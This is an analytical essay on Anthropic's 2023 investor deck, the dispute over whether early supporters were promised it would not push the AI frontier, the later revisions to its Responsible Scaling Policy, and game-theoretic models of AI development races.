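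The decision may not have gained much time. In a 2023 online discussion, one participant gave only about a 30% chance that people at OpenAI had heard about Claude or seen a demonstration, and had developed ChatGPT partly in response. Another replied that a secret model speeds up a race less than one that rivals know about, and that a public demonstration or release speeds it up more than either. On that view, Anthropic still deserves credit because OpenAI was the one to release a model publicly.

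### The essay of March 2023

Anthropic's main written statement on restraint from before the deck became news is *Core views on AI safety*, an essay published on 8 March 2023. In it, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research (work that makes models better at tasks of all kinds) because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities, even without publishing them.

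The essay also confirmed that Anthropic had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and prioritized safety research over public release. Anthropic had now begun deploying Claude because "the gap between it and the public state of the art is smaller". Some readers inferred from "smaller" that Claude was still slightly ahead of publicly available models. If so, Anthropic was already relaxing its restraint on release. Any such lead ended the following week, when OpenAI released GPT-4.

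In the essay, Anthropic defended working with frontier models as necessary for safety research and did not promise to stay behind the frontier. It planned to commit not to develop models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could meet safety standards.

### What the September 2022 date implies

A month later the public learned that Anthropic had already decided to commercialize. In the deck, as quoted by The Memo, Anthropic wrote that it had become "convinced of the necessity of commercialization", which it "fully committed to in September". The newsletter added the year 2022 in brackets, which must be right if the deck dates from early 2023. Anthropic also said it had developed a go-to-market strategy, a plan for whom to sell to and how.

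If the date is accurate, Anthropic committed itself to selling its technology before FTX, the source of most of its early money, went bankrupt on 11 November, and before OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November showed how popular a chatbot could be. In that case, neither event explains the decision, and the expected cost of larger models is a likelier reason. Talks with Google may also have played a part, since the first side letter between the two companies dates from October 2022.

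The commitment also came within weeks of the decision to hold Claude back, since three months before ChatGPT's release was the end of August. The two decisions are compatible if Anthropic meant to sell Claude later and to selected customers first. Singh's account supports this. A few partners, including the search engine DuckDuckGo and the question-and-answer site Quora, had been testing Claude for months before its formal launch in March 2023.

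Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, which was probably a large commercial sacrifice, but by that autumn it had already decided to sell Claude. The explanation in the March essay is also incomplete. A smaller gap is a reason to deploy Claude in 2023 rather than 2022, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic wanted to sell Claude at all. The company had made that decision six months earlier and didn't mention it in the passage explaining the deployment.

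The date is open to some doubt because Anthropic was writing for investors after ChatGPT had set off a rush into AI, when it would have helped to appear to have anticipated the market. "Fully committed" could also mean anything from early planning to a firm decision. The partner tests and the agreement with Google make autumn 2022 plausible, but they don't prove the decision came in September.

### The deck and the four kinds of restraint

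#### Training

The reported compute figure is easy to reconcile with Amodei's 2022 standard. In a footnote to the March essay, Anthropic guessed that the best models of 2023 used about 50 times the compute of GPT-3, which comes to about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^25 operations would not have been the largest in the world even in spring 2023. The claim that it would be several orders of magnitude larger than any other model, which would have made it "way bigger", was wrong.

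The promised tenfold gain in capability is harder to judge. In the same footnote, Anthropic expected the compute used for the largest models to grow around 1,000-fold over five years. At a steady pace, that is tenfold every 20 months. Over the 18 months planned for Claude-Next, the growth would be

10^(18/20) ≈ 7.9-fold

If "ten times more capable" meant ten times the compute, Anthropic was planning a model about 1.3 times as large as the largest it expected to exist by then, which would be close to keeping pace. If Anthropic meant ten times as much useful work, there is no comparable forecast to test the plan against.

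The deck's ambition is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's public statements than its numbers are. A company can stay "reasonably close to state of the art" from second or third place. But in the deck, Anthropic predicted that a few companies would take a permanent lead, and asked for the money to compete. If it believed this prediction, falling slightly behind in 2025 or 2026 could have meant permanently losing its place near the frontier. The prediction therefore gave Anthropic a reason to race even if it only wanted to stay close enough to do safety research.

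#### Release

The published wording is too vague to show that the deck conflicted with Anthropic's statements about release. Anthropic could have sold Claude in a dozen industries and still waited for competitors to match each new model before releasing it. But investors who paid for a billion-dollar model would have wanted Anthropic to sell it as soon as it was ready, because every month of waiting would have reduced their return.

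Anthropic did not hold Claude 3 back. Perrigo wrote that when it was released in March 2024, it was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public. Neither the 2022 interview nor the 2023 essay ruled out such a release, although some early supporters say Amodei had given them private assurances.

#### Publication

Nothing in the deck's reported contents indicates that Anthropic planned to publish more of its capabilities research. A company that hopes to stay ahead has a commercial reason to keep its methods secret, so Anthropic gave up little by withholding this research. Its restraint is also poor evidence of its motives, because a developer worried about a race and one trying to win it would both withhold their research.

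Constitutional AI is a difficult case for Anthropic's publication policy. In the essay, Anthropic counted it as "alignment capabilities" research, which develops ways of making models more helpful, honest and harmless. It had published the method in detail in December 2022. But elsewhere in the essay, Anthropic gave the method as an early example of AI speeding up AI research, because it reduced the need for human feedback. Publishing it could therefore have helped competitors move faster, if the method was as powerful as the deck's phrase "AI self-teaching" suggests. The published results indicate that the phrase oversold the method, in which case Anthropic had kept to its policy.

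#### Promotion

The deck conflicts most clearly with Amodei's statement that Anthropic shouldn't build up excitement about giant models. A year after he said this, the company told investors about a planned model ten times more capable than any other and a lead that nobody could close.

Anthropic can reply that it showed the slides privately and that a journalist made them public. Hype matters mostly because it draws other companies and their money into a race, and a confidential deck reaches far fewer people than a product launch. But investors can fund competitors, and slides shown to many of them often leak. Anthropic had also accepted that private audiences matter when it promised to be careful with demonstrations "even without publication". A slide about a model that did not yet exist fits the purpose of that promise but not its wording, which covered only demonstrations of what models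 could do.

The deck's line about automating "large portions of the economy" was less of a departure. Anthropic had already written in the essay that most or all knowledge work might be automatable "in the not-too-distant future". The deck presented this expectation as a reason to invest, whereas the essay presented it as a warning. Anthropic added in the essay that it might prefer slower progress, and that competitive races could lead companies or nations to deploy AI systems they couldn't trust.

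### A commercial turn or a hidden plan

VentureBeat wrote that the deck put Anthropic's commercial focus "on full display". The September date supports this, but any "turn" toward commerce came at least half a year before April 2023, and Anthropic had talked about deploying its systems since 2021.

VentureBeat's larger worry was industrial capture, the control of AI by a few companies, though its article included some evidence against this. About 5,000 people had just attended an open-source AI event in San Francisco, and researchers had released a series of cheap models based on Meta's LLaMA. But start-ups were struggling to rent the computers they needed, while Anthropic had Google's cloud and OpenAI had Microsoft's. The article also cited an internal email by Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, who thought that the first company to release a product wins in the long run just because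 it started first. Anthropic had passed up that advantage in 2022, and its later growth suggests that Schillace was wrong about chatbots.

Industrial capture is a different problem from a lack of restraint, and some kinds of restraint make it worse. When a developer stops publishing its methods, knowledge becomes more concentrated in the few companies that can afford to rediscover them. VentureBeat noted that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had, like Anthropic, suggested that the industry might have to stop publishing openly.

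Remmelt Ellen, a critic of Anthropic who has supported AI safety research teams, reached a harsher conclusion in 2025. In his account, Anthropic raised its first money from people who cared about AI safety, then turned to other investors with a plan to compete on capabilities, which it kept from its earlier supporters until a journalist revealed it. Ellen had understood the March essay to mean that Anthropic would avoid releasing models much stronger than ChatGPT and compete on safety and reliability.

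Ellen pointed to Anthropic's later releases. In July 2023, Claude could take in about 100,000 tokens of text at once, roughly three times as many as ChatGPT. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, and in October 2024 it released an early version of an agent that could operate a computer. Ellen conceded that none of these was a major advance beyond the state of the art, and that one could argue Anthropic had kept its original commitments, perhaps only because it had nothing much stronger to release. His examples also show that such a commitment is hard to check, since a model can handle longer text than its competitors and still be worse in most other ways.

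The best reply to Ellen is that Anthropic had never hidden its intention to work near the frontier. Amodei said in the 2022 interview that Anthropic should build large models, and the company defended the policy at length in the essay, a month before the deck became news. Start-ups rarely publish their pitch decks, so confidentiality alone is weak evidence of deception. But outsiders didn't know how much money Anthropic wanted, when it had committed itself to commercialization, or that it expected the race to produce permanent winners.

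Those omissions matter because they concern Anthropic's incentives. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, Matuschak called it "awfully unpersuasive", partly because it did not discuss the incentives of the founders, funders or employees, all of whom would face strong pressure to accelerate. Knowing about the September commitment would have given readers a better idea of how strong that pressure was.

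Amodei had also set a stricter standard than start-ups usually do. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said a company should give investors, employees and the outside world the right expectations and then meet them, "so no one is surprised by what you're doing". In April 2023, the deck surprised many people who had followed Anthropic for its safety work.

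## Whether investors and supporters were told different things

Some of those people concluded that Anthropic had told its investors one thing and its supporters in AI safety another. Their charge has three premises:

1. In the deck, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best 2025/26 models would be impossible to catch, and that their money would help make Anthropic one of them.
2. Dario Amodei led several early supporters to believe that Anthropic would not push the frontier of publicly available AI.
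3. He could not have meant both.

The published quotations mostly support the first premise, although investors had to infer that they referred to Anthropic. The second premise rests on private conversations. People who accept the first two premises still disagree about the third.

### What early supporters say they heard

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was among Anthropic's first investors. Amodei gave him the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", according to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a June 2024 forum post about the Anthropic model of that name. Moskovitz's own statement is no longer online but survives in other people's quotations and screenshots. The date of his conversation with Amodei is not public, which matters because an assurance from 2021 would mean something different from one given while Anthropic was showing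 the deck.

In *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, a March 2024 discussion on the forum LessWrong, gwern described talking with Amodei at some length in late October 2022 about Anthropic's plans. As gwern understood it, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but give customers access only to "second-best models". It would wait for another developer to release something stronger before catching up, to stay competitive without speeding up the race. This is the most detailed first-hand account, but gwern published it well over a year after the conversation. Gwern had also seen Moskovitz's version by then, so the two reports aren't fully independent.

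The evidence about Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, is weaker. Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, wrote in November 2025 that Singh had formed the same impression as Moskovitz. Samin's account is second-hand, and he did not quote Singh. If Singh heard the assurance around the time FTX invested, in April 2022, he heard it before Anthropic decided to commercialize.

Samin also wrote that Anthropic's leaders had made the same promise to many others, including people considering jobs there, but he didn't name them. One critic said in 2024 that Anthropic employees had privately confirmed the implication, but declined to identify them. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* also cites nonpublic sources, but it names one employee, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who said that Anthropic wanted to avoid "making things worse (advancing capabilities, race dynamics, etc)". His statement falls well short of a promise never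 to release the best model.

Two people with direct knowledge agree on the substance. Their agreement is fairly good evidence of what they understood but weaker evidence of what Amodei said, since neither has published notes or a recording, and gwern, too, called it an "impression".

### The argument after Claude 3's release

Anthropic announced Claude 3 as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". One critic on LessWrong argued that the announcement was wrong if Claude 3 was no better than its competitors, and that if it was better, Anthropic was doing what it had let people believe it wouldn't do. The critic quoted the deck's sentence about 2025/26, took it to mean that Anthropic was racing to build artificial general intelligence, and asked the company to say plainly whether it intended to push the frontier.

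The benchmarks didn't settle whether Claude 3 Opus had advanced the frontier. Anthropic mainly compared it with the original GPT-4. OpenAI's November 2023 version beat Opus on every test for which both had scores, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that a newer GPT-4 had reportedly scored higher. One participant who defended the release thought Anthropic could match a year-old model and still stay behind the frontier. After working with Opus for a day, they wrote that it did advance the frontier "at least a little".

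This uncertainty ended three months later, in June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mowshowitz (2024), in *On Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, had "no doubt" that it moved the public frontier forward. By then, at the latest, Anthropic was not following the policy that Moskovitz and gwern had described. Another forum user reported asking the company whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. Anthropic said it did not, and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably ahead when it came out.

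Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a conflicting first-hand account in the LessWrong discussion. Before he joined, he had tried to understand the company's strategy and never got the impression that it wouldn't advance the state of the art. He remembered something "more amorphous", in which Anthropic would think carefully about when to release models and would advance capabilities for the sake of safety work. Anthropic evidently didn't leave everyone with the same impression. This could have happened because listeners filled in gaps for themselves, which would help Amodei's case, or because he adjusted the message to the listener.

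Another critic argued that if Amodei told investors in the deck that he hoped for an insurmountable lead, but told Moskovitz that he was committed to avoiding any meaningful lead, it seemed that "one of those claims was a lie".

### Could Amodei have meant both?

Gwern, who had received one of the assurances, saw no direct contradiction. According to gwern's duopoly argument, a company can hold back its best model and still be impossible to catch. This fits the reported assurances closely, because Moskovitz's wording is about "a launch" and gwern's version expressly allowed Anthropic to train models beyond the frontier. The third premise is therefore false as a matter of logic.

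The critic replied that investors would hardly accept this, and that they would be surprised if Anthropic had asked for billions of dollars while promising never to release a substantially better product than its main competitor. Gwern answered with the example of a start-up, evidently OpenAI, that raised tens of billions of dollars after telling investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warning that it might cancel their returns if the product succeeded.

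The OpenAI example shows that investors will accept very strange terms. But OpenAI disclosed its terms, and no published account of Anthropic's deck mentions a limit on releases. If Anthropic told the Series C investors about such a limit, gwern's reconciliation works. If it had the policy but didn't tell them, they invested without knowing about a commercial handicap.

Another participant suggested that "anyone" might mean new companies. Anthropic could aim to get far enough ahead that a newcomer such as the French developer Mistral would struggle to keep up, while staying level with OpenAI or slightly behind it. The critic agreed that this would remove the contradiction but called it a strange way to read a pitch for a billion dollars, where "anyone" would naturally include OpenAI. The published wording allows either reading, but an investor had no reason to think that Anthropic planned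 to let OpenAI go first.

A third defence was that start-ups routinely oversell themselves to investors. The defender also thought that a bold pitch might do some good by drawing money away from more dangerous developers. The critic doubted that Anthropic had made it any harder for OpenAI to raise money. The defender largely accepted this, but suggested that the money Anthropic raised would otherwise have gone to start-ups that cared less about safety or to Google's own projects.

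Saying that Anthropic oversold itself to investors is a poor defence, whatever effect the overselling had on OpenAI. It defends the assurances to Moskovitz and gwern only by conceding that Anthropic exaggerated, which is half the original charge. The critic also thought that if Anthropic actually planned to avoid getting meaningfully ahead, predicting a permanent lead went far beyond ordinary exaggeration.

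### A priority or a promise

Anthropic's employees have mostly replied that the company never made a commitment. One forum user raised Moskovitz's belief with several of them at a social gathering. They reportedly said that restraint at the frontier had been among their "de facto strategic priorities at the time" but never an explicit policy. The account is second-hand and the employees are anonymous, but it agrees with what Mowshowitz concluded in 2024. He found that Anthropic had made clear it would try to avoid advancing the frontier and saw advancing it as a downside, but had apparently made no hard promise.

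Some outsiders put more of the blame on the listeners. One argued that people in the AI safety community tend to treat a statement of current intentions as a solemn vow and get very upset when the speaker does something else. Another found it implausible that a company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars from investors would ever hold back in this way, and thought supporters should have known better. The reply was that Anthropic started before ChatGPT set off the rush into AI, when such restraint was more plausible.

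A priority is different from a promise, but that doesn't fully answer the complaint. Moskovitz reported a commitment, and as an experienced investor he presumably knew what the word meant. Critics also pointed out that different people had picked up the same supposed misunderstanding over several years, always in a form that benefited Anthropic. The impression made the company more attractive to engineers and donors who worried about an AI race. Anthropic could have corrected it at any time with a short public statement, which people were asking for in March 2024.

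The remaining defence is that Anthropic's plans changed. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought that Anthropic had intended to stay at the frontier without pushing it until about mid-2022, and had changed course in late 2022 or early 2023, perhaps because of ChatGPT. If Gwern's date is right and Amodei still held to the old policy in late October 2022, Anthropic had only about five months to abandon it before the deck became news. FTX collapsed, ChatGPT was released and Google invested in Anthropic during those months, so a sincere change of mind is quite possible.

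The difference is harder to explain by ChatGPT's release alone. According to the deck, Anthropic had already committed to commercialization in September 2022, a month before Amodei spoke to gwern. That decision is compatible with selling second-best models, but gwern's account doesn't mention it.

Critics replied that even a justified change should have been announced to the people who had relied on the old policy. Hubinger and others pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, in which Anthropic committed to developing stronger models only as fast as it could adopt suitable safety measures. They took this to mean that pushing the frontier was acceptable if Anthropic judged it safe. But Anthropic did not state in the policy that an earlier position had lapsed. The critic who began the exchange had read it as a promise to scale responsibly while staying at or behind the frontier,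 which the text also allowed.

Anthropic handled a later reversal more openly. In February 2026 it dropped that policy's central commitment, which was to stop training and refuse to deploy a model if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards. According to Futurism, chief science officer Jared Kaplan said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". People could disagree with his reasons, but they knew what had changed and when, whereas Anthropic never had to announce a change to its unwritten assurance.

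### Samin's account and the range of explanations

In his November 2025 post, Samin began a long case against Anthropic's leaders with the frontier assurance. Most of the case concerned lobbying, corporate governance and changes to written policies. He demanded that Anthropic either admit that its policy had changed because circumstances had, or explain how its releases fit the old one. He also wrote that some of the people who had received the promise now thought Amodei had betrayed it.

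One reader, who disclosed owning a lot of OpenAI shares, objected that Samin was trying to lower trust in Anthropic rather than work out what had happened. The reader wanted him to separate his evidence from his inferences, compare Anthropic with a stated standard, and allow for leaders changing their minds. Samin asked for examples of unfairness and got some, but they concerned other parts of the post. The objection is somewhat persuasive against his overall verdict that Anthropic is "untrustworthy", but less so against the claim about Singh, which is specific and which Singh could confirm or deny.

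Another reader thought it extremely implausible that Anthropic's leaders were coordinating to deceive their own staff, because many of those staff had left OpenAI in protest at similar conduct and would be hard to fool. This reader expected more ordinary failings, such as biased beliefs and self-serving accounts that don't feel like deception to the people who give them.

The forum user who had questioned Anthropic's employees set out six possible explanations. They call for different evidence:

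| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| Moskovitz and gwern read too much into what Amodei said | Notes from the time in which he speaks of trying, or of present intentions |
| Amodei explained the policy badly | Confused or conflicting explanations to staff in the same months |
| He changed his mind | Internal documents that state the old policy and give reasons for dropping it |
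| He chose words that would reassure without binding him | Signs that he knew what Moskovitz believed and decided not to correct it |
| He lied | Plans to release frontier models that predate the assurances |
| He deceived himself | Sincere private statements of restraint alongside decisions that contradicted it |

The forum user argued that even poor communication would be a serious fault in someone raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology. The exact explanation may not matter much to a person deciding whether to rely on Amodei's next assurance, but it matters for judging the deck, because a change of mind would mean both audiences heard the truth as it stood at the time.

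Moskovitz could easily provide some of this evidence by giving the date of his conversation. If it took place after Anthropic began showing the deck, a change of mind would no longer explain the difference. Any Series C investor could say whether Anthropic mentioned a limit on releases. The most likely account, based on what is public, is that Amodei described a real intention, that at least two listeners heard a firmer commitment, and that Anthropic let them keep believing it after its plans changed. Amodei could have been lying, but nobody has produced a document or witness showing that he meant to break the assurance when he gave it.

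### Whether the pitch could be fraud

The critic who called overselling an inadequate excuse also wondered whether Anthropic's pitch might amount to criminal fraud, but was unsure. The critic suggested that Anthropic would have deceived the deck's investors if it had promised them a commanding lead while secretly planning not to take one.

The main US rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, covers private share sales as well as public ones. It prohibits false statements of material fact, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. It also prohibits half-truths, which are statements that mislead investors because the seller left something out. The seller must have acted knowingly or, in most courts, with extreme recklessness. Courts usually reject claims based on vague promotion, such as "we will lead the industry," because a reasonable investor wouldn't rely on it.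 Lawyers call this puffery, as opposed to a statement of fact such as "we have signed ten customers."

In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about the documents for a public share offering, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still create liability if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it contains a false fact, or if it misleads because the speaker left out facts about its basis. For example, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful may mislead investors if it never consulted a lawyer. Lower courts have since applied much of this reasoning to claims under Rule 10b-5.

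Anthropic worded the deck's prediction as a belief. The prediction was not fraudulent if the company's leaders believed it, even if it proves wrong. A secret policy of releasing only second-best models would be a stronger basis for a claim, because it would have affected future revenue and could have made an optimistic pitch a half-truth. But investors who sue, unlike regulators and prosecutors, must also show that they lost money, and those who bought in the Series C have made enormous gains.

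Moskovitz would instead complain that Amodei won his support with a promise he didn't intend to keep. US law can treat such a promise as a false statement, but only an assurance given before Moskovitz bought his shares could have induced him to buy them. Gwern's conversation, as described, didn't involve a share purchase, so securities law would probably not apply to it.

The published fragments aren't enough to establish whether investors and supporters were told different things. They don't include the risk warnings that normally accompany a share sale, the purchase agreement, or what Anthropic's executives said when investors asked about the company's plans for releasing models.

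## The safety case for raising billions to reach the frontier

Anthropic justifies competing at the frontier as a way to make AI safer, including the AI that its rivals build. The argument appears in its March 2023 essay on AI safety and in two essays that Amodei published in autumn 2026. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Powerful AI is coming soon, whatever Anthropic does.
2. Some safety problems, and some methods for solving them, appear only in large models.
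3. Building and studying those models costs billions of dollars.
4. A careful company at the frontier can influence how its competitors behave and what laws governments pass.
5. Anthropic should therefore raise the money.

The 2023 essay didn't put a price on the third step. The deck did, a month later.

### Would powerful AI come anyway?

In the essay, Anthropic argued mainly from trends. The compute used for the largest models had been growing tenfold a year. In 2019 its researchers had thought that logical reasoning, or handling images as well as text, might be "walls" that would stop progress, but models had since overcome several of these obstacles. Training a model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so developers could spend much more. Anthropic acknowledged that this view might be "completely wrongheaded", but thought it more likely right than not.

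These trends suggest that somebody would build powerful AI without Anthropic, but not that they would do it as soon. A new competitor hires researchers, attracts investors and gives the others a reason to release sooner. Amodei (2026) conceded part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field", though nobody has measured by how much. Amazon and Google might have spent their billions on their own models if they hadn't invested in Anthropic, but OpenAI would have had one fewer strong competitor.

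One company can speed up the field much more easily than it can slow it down, because the others carry on when it stops. "It's coming anyway" is therefore a decent reason not to stop alone, but it does little to justify pushing ahead. Amodei now thinks the pace matters a great deal, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he asked the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

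Readers of an online forum about AI risk argued over the same point when the deck became news in April 2023. One was sad to see "even more people speedrunning the extinction of everything of value". Another objected that people had once made similar claims about particle accelerators. Someone replied that physicists had soberly assessed those risks before going ahead, and that nobody had done this for AI. A third reader thought Anthropic was following OpenAI's path, and had come to favour political limits on AI over technical safety research, which had far fewer people and much less money than work on making models stronger.

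The calmest response was that Anthropic was "keeping pace in the arms jog", which was bad but hardly news. That reader was right about the reported compute figure, which was about half of what OpenAI had used for GPT-4. The sentence about an uncatchable lead is harder to describe as just keeping pace. Another reader asked people not to use the word "race", in case it drew in new competitors such as the US Department of Defense. Someone else thought the incentives made it an arms race whatever people called it.

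### Does safety research need the best model?

Anthropic gave four reasons for studying large models. First, the most serious dangers might arise only in systems close to human ability. Second, methods such as constitutional AI work only on large models. Third, researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow. Fourth, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably come only from experiments on them.

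All four are reasons to have a large model, but not necessarily the largest. Anthropic developed constitutional AI on a model of 52 billion parameters, which probably took less than a hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-4. The concern in the essay was that safety researchers would only ever work with systems "far behind the frontier", but a model six months old is not far behind. Anthropic used Claude as an internal research model for most of a year before selling it.

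If a new danger can appear suddenly in one generation of models, safety researchers have more reason to work on the best model as models approach human ability. A team six months behind would study the danger only after the leader's customers had encountered it. But researchers don't have to own the frontier model to study it. The leader could give outsiders early access, and Anthropic has begun to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Researchers who work this way still depend on the owner's permission.

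It is also doubtful that a frontier model cost billions in 2023. Including experiments, a model of the size reported in the deck would probably have cost a few hundred million dollars at most. Anthropic needed the rest of the $5 billion to sell AI in a dozen industries and to keep competing as costs rose. That spending makes sense only if the company's influence on others is worth that much, so the argument depends mostly on its fourth step.

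### The race to the top

Amodei calls this influence the "race to the top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity pushes other companies to copy it. He insists that this isn't a plan to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes a dangerous one. When a recruit says a practice made them choose Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

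He gives no example that outsiders could check. Matuschak had already asked, in his notes on the 2023 essay, whether other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work, and why. Amodei's answer is that a leading company can influence others more, although he thinks a company in second or third place still has some influence. If so, the influence Anthropic gains by leading has to be weighed against how much it speeds up AI development.

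The best test of the safety case is the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks. Under the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place if a model passed a certain level of ability, for example in helping people make biological weapons. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if those safeguards weren't ready.

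| Version | Date | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Ties levels of ability to required safeguards, with a pause if they are not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps that commitment, but makes the tests and safeguards less specific and doubles the testing interval to six months |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes theft by sophisticated insiders from the security standard for the next level |
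| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the unconditional pause and separates Anthropic's own plans from its advice to the industry |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefines the threshold for AI-accelerated research |

Some early lapses were small. Anthropic (2026) recorded on its policy updates page that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other tests. The May 2025 change looks worse, because Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month that it first applied that standard to a model. It said it did this because the dangers in question didn't come mainly from insiders stealing the model.

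When Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, it assessed its own record (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. California, New York and the European Union had begun requiring developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic had also built better filters to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and some competitors had introduced similar ones.

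Anthropic had also expected its thresholds to produce agreement about when AI was dangerous. Instead, its models entered a "zone of ambiguity", where they passed the quick biology tests but nobody could show whether this made them dangerous in practice. Longer laboratory studies weren't finished until after stronger models were out. The US government had done little, and one company might be unable to implement some of the safeguards for later levels alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

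Anthropic's new policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), also rests on the argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. That may well be true, but the argument applied equally in September 2023, when Anthropic promised to pause.

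Critics mostly objected to how Anthropic had described the old promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the rewrite, pointed out that the company could always revise the policy and had explicitly reserved the right to relax it if other developers weren't making similar commitments. But he accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic replied under the post that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way. They had contrasted it with the vaguer assurances about not pushing the frontier, and told him to hold the company to it.

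The rewrite left two commitments to delay, both of which depend on what competitors do. Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will also delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

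That last commitment covers the situation the deck predicted. A company with a three-month lead can spend up to about three months on safety before the obligation lapses, and a company that nobody could catch would have no deadline. But Anthropic itself judges whether it is in the lead and whether a model is highly capable. The policy defines "highly capable" by the threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic said on 10 November 2026, relying on a forecast, that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic had written a day earlier that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet it. Outsiders know too little about the unreleased models of OpenAI and Google to say whether the commitment now applies, and Anthropic may not know either.

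The race to the top has spread practices that required little sacrifice from competitors, such as publishing a framework or filtering dangerous requests, but not pausing, the most demanding commitment in the first policy. No competitor's promise made Anthropic confident enough to keep its own, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no single company could slow down without regulation. In autumn 2026, Amodei therefore proposed laws to impose limits that example alone had not.

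### How a race trades safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI and can get ahead by skipping precautions. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

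A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. However, it would have won one race in n anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

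s = µ / (en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, each chooses s = 1/2, and half of all races end in disaster.

The model gives different results if teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the second team:

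s = Δ / e

At that level, the second team would gain nothing by taking more risks to overtake it. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

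The belief that a lead can't be caught increases risk mainly by raising enmity between teams. If the loser of one cycle can win the next, losing costs a team a year or two of revenue. If the first winner wins for good, losing is much worse, so a team will accept more risk to avoid it. In the table, doubling the enmity between two teams that know nothing about each other raises the chance of disaster from zero to one half. The belief increases risk even if it is false, because teams act on what they expect.

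Adding a team usually also raises the risk. With e = 1 and no information, a third competitor raises it from 50% to 67%. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win.

The model also contains a good argument for Anthropic's fundraising. A team that takes every precaution still wins if its capability exceeds its rival's by more than the precautions the rival has skipped. Money buys capability, so a rich and careful company could win without skipping any. The situation is safest when one team already has a secure lead, because Δ is large. It is most dangerous when several companies are close together and each believes the next generation of AI will decide the race, which is roughly how the deck described 2025 and 2026.

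The race Armstrong and colleagues describe has a single finish line, and precautions only slow a team down. In practice, customers may pay more for a model they can trust. Their race also leaves out the possibility that one team's safety research helps another, which a race to the top is meant to encourage. The percentages illustrate how the pressures work and are not estimates of real risk.

### What would make cooperation possible

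Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would let companies escape such a race. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, and Askell later joined Anthropic. They considered two companies that can each develop AI responsibly ("cooperate") or cut corners ("defect"). A company should cooperate if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

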